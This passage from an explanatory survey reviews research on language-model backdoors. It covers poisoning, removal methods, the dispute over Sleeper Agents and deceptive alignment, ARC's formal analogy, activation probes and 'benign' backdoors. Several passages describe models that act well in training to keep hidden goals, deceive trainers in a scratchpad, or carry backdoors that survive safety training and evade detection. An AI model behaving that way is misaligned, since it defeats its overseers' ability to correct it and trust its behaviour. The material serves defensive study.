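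Their method trains the poisoned model to guess its own trigger. The model proposes a candidate, the researchers add it to ten requests, and the model receives a reward based on how many of them produce the bad behaviour, plus a bonus if the candidate is short. The guesses were useless at first, but for four of the five backdoors they improved abruptly during training. The coding model improved more slowly because it kept finding ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that also led to insecure code.

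Shen and colleagues then retrained the model on its best guesses at the trigger, paired with safe answers. For the jailbreak backdoor, the attack's success rate with the trigger fell from 79% to 5%. The same retraining with guesses from two weaker methods left it at 71 to 74%. This supports the worry about adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, because retraining nearly removed the backdoor only when it used the right prompt.

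The defender in this experiment has unusual advantages. Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, and they mix the corrective examples into the original poisoned training data. A company that trained its own model might have that data, but the bookshop, which downloaded a checkpoint, would not.

Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B as an agent that calls tools, with planted actions such as deleting a file or transferring money.

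Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of cases. In others, the original trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. After the second step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. The original backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were the same type, such as two place names.

These removal rates are much better than BackdoorLLM's, but the experiment's design may have helped. Huang and colleagues trained the model to announce in a set phrase that it had recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to include such an announcement. The announcement also gave the two backdoors something in common, so training on one could affect the other.

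The announcement showed that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. After the team trained models to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the harmful action, the models stopped taking the action but still recognised the trigger. A test that counts only harmful actions would report the backdoor as gone.

### Clean data can help the attacker

Clean training data does not always weaken a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, using requests that all contained the same user name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise.

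The clean lists provided a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so the training can attribute the German influence to either. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean data matches the poisoned data, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (exactly the same kind). The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching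 clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

The effect also appeared with a harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, under a system prompt that asked for it. With that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 15.7% when they mixed in the model's own honest answers to similar tasks. Mixing in general instructions raised it to 9.7%, and mixing in school mathematics problems did not raise it.

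The clean and poisoned examples were part of the same training run, so this is evidence about how backdoors form, not about whether clean fine-tuning afterwards would strengthen them. It also suggests that if developers test a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone, the batch may look harmless until they combine it with the rest of the data. The safe answers in BackdoorLLM's jailbreak training mix provided this kind of contrast.

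### Which conditions seem to decide persistence

Removing a backdoor seems to depend mostly on whether later training includes the trigger, or something the model treats in a similar way. It also helps if the new examples contradict the planted behaviour. Safety training on ordinary prompts may do neither, which would explain why it can improve a model's visible behaviour without removing the backdoor.

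Misbehaviour can also survive safety training when nobody has chosen a trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work by Dubiński and others on models that had become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning. Further training on helpful and harmless answers suppressed the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original training data.

The details of the removal training also matter. The CROW paper and BackdoorLLM report identical success rates for planted refusals on Llama-2-7B without a defense, so they probably used the same poisoned models. Both then fine-tuned on 100 clean examples from the same dataset, but the average success rate fell to 38% in BackdoorLLM and only to 66% in the CROW paper. A single result like this is therefore weak evidence about whether fine-tuning in general removes backdoors. Much longer clean training can have an effect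 that 100 examples don't. Souly and colleagues gradually weakened a language-switching backdoor this way.

Attackers can also make backdoors harder to remove. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors at once, the defensive backdoor erased about 36% of them, compared with 56% of backdoors planted alone. They also cite a 2026 attack by Cui and others in which the poisoned examples change the weights in the same direction as clean training, so that further fine-tuning is less likely to undo the backdoor. Li's team mostly tested attacks that weren't designed to resist removal, so real backdoors could be harder to remove.

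The largest remaining gap in the evidence is whether removal methods work on large models. Nearly all the removal tests since *Sleeper Agents* used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. If backdoors do persist more in larger models, as Hubinger and colleagues found, a defence that works in these tests may fail on the much larger models that most people use.

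## What do planted backdoors show about misaligned models?

Hubinger and colleagues had two dangers in mind when they planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. One is model poisoning, in which someone deliberately trains a model to misbehave under certain conditions. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an introduction to the experiment, gives the example of a company releasing helpful AI tools that make deliberate errors inside a rival's network. The other is deceptive alignment, a hypothesised case that involves no attacker. A model with goals of its own recognises that it is in training and behaves well so that training doesn't change those goals, expecting to act on them later.

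A poisoned model and a deceptively aligned model would both pass their tests and misbehave later when some condition appeared. An attacker chooses that condition in a poisoned model, while in a deceptively aligned model it could be any clue that training is over. Because the two look alike from outside, Hubinger and colleagues used planted backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, which nobody could study directly. Researchers call such stand-ins "model organisms", after the animals that biologists use to study human disease. According to AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), the aim is to build models with various kinds of misalignment, then study how it occurs and whether anyone can remove it.

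In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues knew of no AI system that had become deceptively aligned. They also thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce a backdoor like theirs, which was unrelated to the model's performance in training. They found it more plausible that deceptive reasoning could develop if it made the model perform well, because training would then reinforce the reasoning as well as the performance.

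### The danger that Li's team writes about

Li's papers are almost entirely about the first danger. *BackdoorLLM* assumes a deliberate attacker, and the agent in *AutoBackdoor* plays the part of a "malicious actor". Even *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes useful backdoors, begins with adversaries who implant hidden behaviours.

All three papers cite *Sleeper Agents* mainly for persistence. AutoBackdoor comes closest to making a claim about deceptive models, in a sentence where Li and colleagues write that the experiment "shows deception can survive safety training". That sentence is part of a survey of planted attacks and doesn't explain how a model could become deceptive without an attacker. Li's slides for NeurIPS, SMU's *Backdoors on LLMs*, list three directions for future work: more advanced attacks, defences against planted jailbreaks, and a better understanding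 of how backdoors work inside a model.

This narrow focus makes the supply-chain argument easier to defend, because it requires only that an attacker can plant a backdoor and that the backdoor lasts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the same distinction in the discussion of *Sleeper Agents*. Hendrycks thought it was easy to argue that malicious actors could create this hazard by poisoning pretraining data, and harder to argue that it would arise naturally.

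The two dangers also call for different precautions. A developer can reduce the risk of poisoning by checking where data and checkpoints come from. Those checks would do little against deceptive alignment, which could develop in a model trained on clean data by an honest company.

### The dispute over *Sleeper Agents*

The researcher Quintin Pope argued that the experiment provides almost no evidence about deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to be deceptive under a certain condition, and they learned it. A model that became deceptive without such training would have done so because of how it generalised from other data. Pope compared the experiment to training an image classifier to attend to shapes, finding that it does, and concluding that such classifiers naturally prefer shapes.

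Hubinger replied that the surprising part was the models' failure to learn to behave well everywhere, which safety training was supposed to teach them. *Sleeper Agents* concludes that standard techniques could fail "once a model exhibits deceptive behavior", but leaves open how often a model would come to exhibit it. Hubinger accepted as fair the objection that deception might never arise. But if critics agreed that developers couldn't remove it once it had, he considered that an important point of agreement.

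Pope's second argument was about the order of training. If the team had mixed the backdoor examples with the safety examples and trained on them all at once, the combined data would plainly have taught the model to behave differently depending on the year, and nobody would have been surprised. Pope argued that the experiment shows only that training on the two sets one after the other gives much the same result. Hubinger answered that one can redescribe any fine-tuning this way. He thought the result was significant because later training often overrides earlier training, and here it did not.

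Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, thought the results were more directly relevant because they bear on one reason for doubting that deceptive alignment will occur. A deceptively aligned model has to keep checking whether it is time to misbehave, and training might eliminate this extra work. A backdoored model also has to check for its trigger, and reinforcement learning failed to remove that check from the large models. Clymer noted that the evidence from training on worked examples was weaker, because misbehaviour fell considerably in the first few steps before levelling off. He also thought that more complex reasoning about when to misbehave might be easier to train away than a check for a keyword.

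Some of the models did reason in the hidden scratchpad about deceiving their trainers. Hubinger pointed out that editing this reasoning could reverse a model's behaviour. One of the paper's authors added that safety training left the reasoning just as deceptive, and that adversarial training made it more so. A critic responded with a reversed thought experiment, in which a model has good behaviour planted behind a trigger and keeps its good reasoning there while researchers train it to be mean in all other situations. Few people would conclude from this that good reasoning in general is hard to train away.

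This last objection affects even the conditional claim. Hubinger and colleagues trained the deceptive reasoning into the model directly, and reasoning that developed by itself could be more or less durable. Thane Ruthenis, who sympathized with both sides, suggested that a naturally deceptive model might have to work out each time whether deception was worthwhile, and that training could well remove such wasteful computation. But the reasoning could also be more durable if it shared its machinery with skills that training rewards. The experiment undermines the assumption that further training automatically removes anything unnecessary. It gives no estimate of how likely deceptive alignment is, and only weak evidence of how long it would last.

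### A formal version of the analogy

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, examines the comparison mathematically in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024). In a talk with the same title, Hilton (2024) explains that ARC did this work because current training methods improve a model's average behaviour on familiar inputs but give no good guarantee about its worst behaviour.

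In the analogy, a well-aligned model corresponds to a clean one and a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one. The trigger corresponds to whatever clue would make the deceptive model misbehave. The main difference is that ordinary training, rather than an adversary, produces the deceptive model. ARC therefore treats the training process as if it were the attacker, and studies a game in which every function answers 0 or 1:

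1. The attacker chooses an original function f from a class of functions F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f on x* but agrees with it on all except a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must work out which.

Step 2 is artificial but necessary. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that rarely disagree and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender could then do no better than guess.

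With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of F. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is, and so how many examples it takes to learn one of them. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of parameters.

The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then has them vote on the input being checked. Suppose the suspect model differs from the original on one input in a million, and each new model is trained on 1,000 inputs. About 99.9% of the new models will have no bad answers in their training data, so the vote approximates the original model's answer. If the suspect model's answer differs from the vote, the input is probably the trigger.

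ARC doubts that the defender's strategy would work against deceptive alignment, even though ε should be small there, as the strategy requires. If ε were large, the model would misbehave often enough in training to be corrected. The strategy works because random sampling tends to miss a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its situation. New models trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

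ARC's second result is that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor that changes the answer on a single input, and no defender with realistic computing power can do meaningfully better than guess. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so exact. However, trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so ARC still considers this kind of concealment a possible problem in practice.

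A defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect that hidden backdoor. ARC compares the key to knowledge of how a model was trained. In the case of deceptive alignment, the developer has that knowledge, but a company that downloads someone else's checkpoint usually doesn't. In this respect, the planted backdoors that Li's team studies may be harder to detect than deceptive alignment, though they are much less speculative.

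### Detecting a backdoor from inside the model

The models from *Sleeper Agents* turned out to be easy to monitor. Anthropic, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), used a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input instead of the model's answers. The team asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, and any new prompt x then gets a score:

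score(x) = a(x) · (a_yes − a_no)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for the prompt, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A high score suggests the model is about to misbehave. The probe needs no example of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it gives its score before the model has written anything.

Probes built this way had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a prompt which sets off the backdoor scores higher than one which doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. The method worked on several base models and on both planted behaviours, insecure code and insults. On a model without a backdoor, it did not separate the same prompts. The probe also detected more than the date in the prompt, since in the model trained to write insecure code, the date had little effect on the score of a question unrelated to code.

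A probe with an AUROC of 99% can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a probe that caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 99 false alarms in every 100. A developer could use such a probe to choose prompts for closer inspection, but probably not to block them automatically.

Anthropic attributes the success to the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions being one of the most prominent patterns in the models' activations. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, although a defender without triggered examples couldn't have known which one to pick. The team suspects that planting the backdoor may have made the pattern so prominent, and says that a naturally deceptive model might not have it.

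There is some evidence for this worry. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* is about deception that comes from training on human feedback, without any poisoning, and a discussion of it reports that simple probes don't generalise to such unintended deception. Misleading people is a weaker fault than deceptive alignment, which also requires the model to reason about its training, but it is closer than a planted backdoor to what the probes would eventually have to detect.

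The same limitation applies to later work on planted behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues found internal features shared by several backdoors, but all of those backdoors came from deliberate fine-tuning. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, two Anthropic teams trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked groups of researchers who didn't know the objective to investigate. This is a more realistic test than one in which the defender already knows what to look for, but the objective was still planted.

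Dubiński and others studied misaligned models whose misbehaviour returned on prompts that resembled their training data. These models fall between the two dangers, because a model can acquire something like a backdoor by accident, without planning anything or knowing that it is in training.

### Backdoors as a means of control

In 2026 Li's emphasis shifted from attacks towards control. Backdoor4Good, released in March, argues that a backdoor is only a mechanism, and that intent and governance determine whether it is a threat or a safety feature. *Position*, a May position paper by Li, Feng and Sun (2026), argues that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for safety, because people must also be able to stop or redirect a system while it is running.

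Backdoor4Good describes a useful backdoor with three components. T is the trigger, A is the mechanism that recognises it, and U is the behaviour the owner wants:

f_B4G(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

The training objective has the same form as BackdoorLLM's, but a loss for the useful behaviour replaces the attacker's loss. The owner puts the trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Li and colleagues trained four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 200 triggered and 200 clean examples for each use. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared, as a range across the four models.

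| Use | Behaviour with the trigger | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses harmful requests | 100% | 0–2% |
| Model identity | Gives a fixed text that identifies its owner | 100% | 0% |
| Style | Answers in a set tone | 94–100% | 0–4% |
| Access control | Unlocks answers for authorised users | 82–100% | 0% |

Li and colleagues report averages of 97% with the trigger and under 2% without it. The 16 individual results average slightly better, at about 98.5% and 0.6%. Their tests are poor evidence for their claim that the models' ordinary abilities stayed intact. Every version of every model scored 50% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as guessing. On a sentiment test, Qwen's score ranged from 72% to 86% depending on which behaviour the team had added, although they describe such scores as nearly identical.

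The rates without the trigger come from ordinary prompts, but access control has to work against people who are trying to get in. Contestants in the trigger-finding competition got past refusals without the exact trigger, so a rate of 0% on ordinary prompts doesn't show that access control is secure. In the safety use, if the refusals depend on a trigger in the system prompt, anyone who can run the model without that prompt can avoid them.

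Persistence was the danger in the earlier papers, but here it is an advantage. The planted behaviours often survived further fine-tuning on general instructions but could weaken after fine-tuning on code. In some models the safety behaviour, which an owner would least want to lose, was among the more fragile. Li and colleagues add that the behaviours last best when later training leaves the system prompt mostly unchanged. A customer who fine-tunes the model with new system instructions could therefore disable a safeguard without noticing.

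Behaviours planted in the same model can also interfere with one another. When the team put all four into each model, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen kept nearly perfect rates, but access control on Gemma-2-9B became much less reliable. Li and colleagues conclude that owners can't just combine such controls, and that future systems need explicit rules for which one takes priority.

The paper's claim that these backdoors are auditable depends on who does the auditing. Li and colleagues call useful triggers "typically transparent", but they also say that the triggers in their experiments are under the owner's control and "invisible to end users". An owner with a list of triggers can test whether each one works as described. A user has no list, and an outside auditor who receives one can't tell whether it is complete. Li and colleagues call for tools that would identify a model's triggers, compare them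 with the owner's declared policies and detect unauthorised ones.

Such tools would have to solve the detection problem from the earlier papers. Until they exist, Backdoor4Good's distinction between a threat and a safety feature depends on trusting the owner, because no one can read intent or governance from a model's weights. Widespread use of benign backdoors could even make inspection harder, because an auditor who found signs of a hidden trigger would have to work out whether it belonged to the owner or an attacker.
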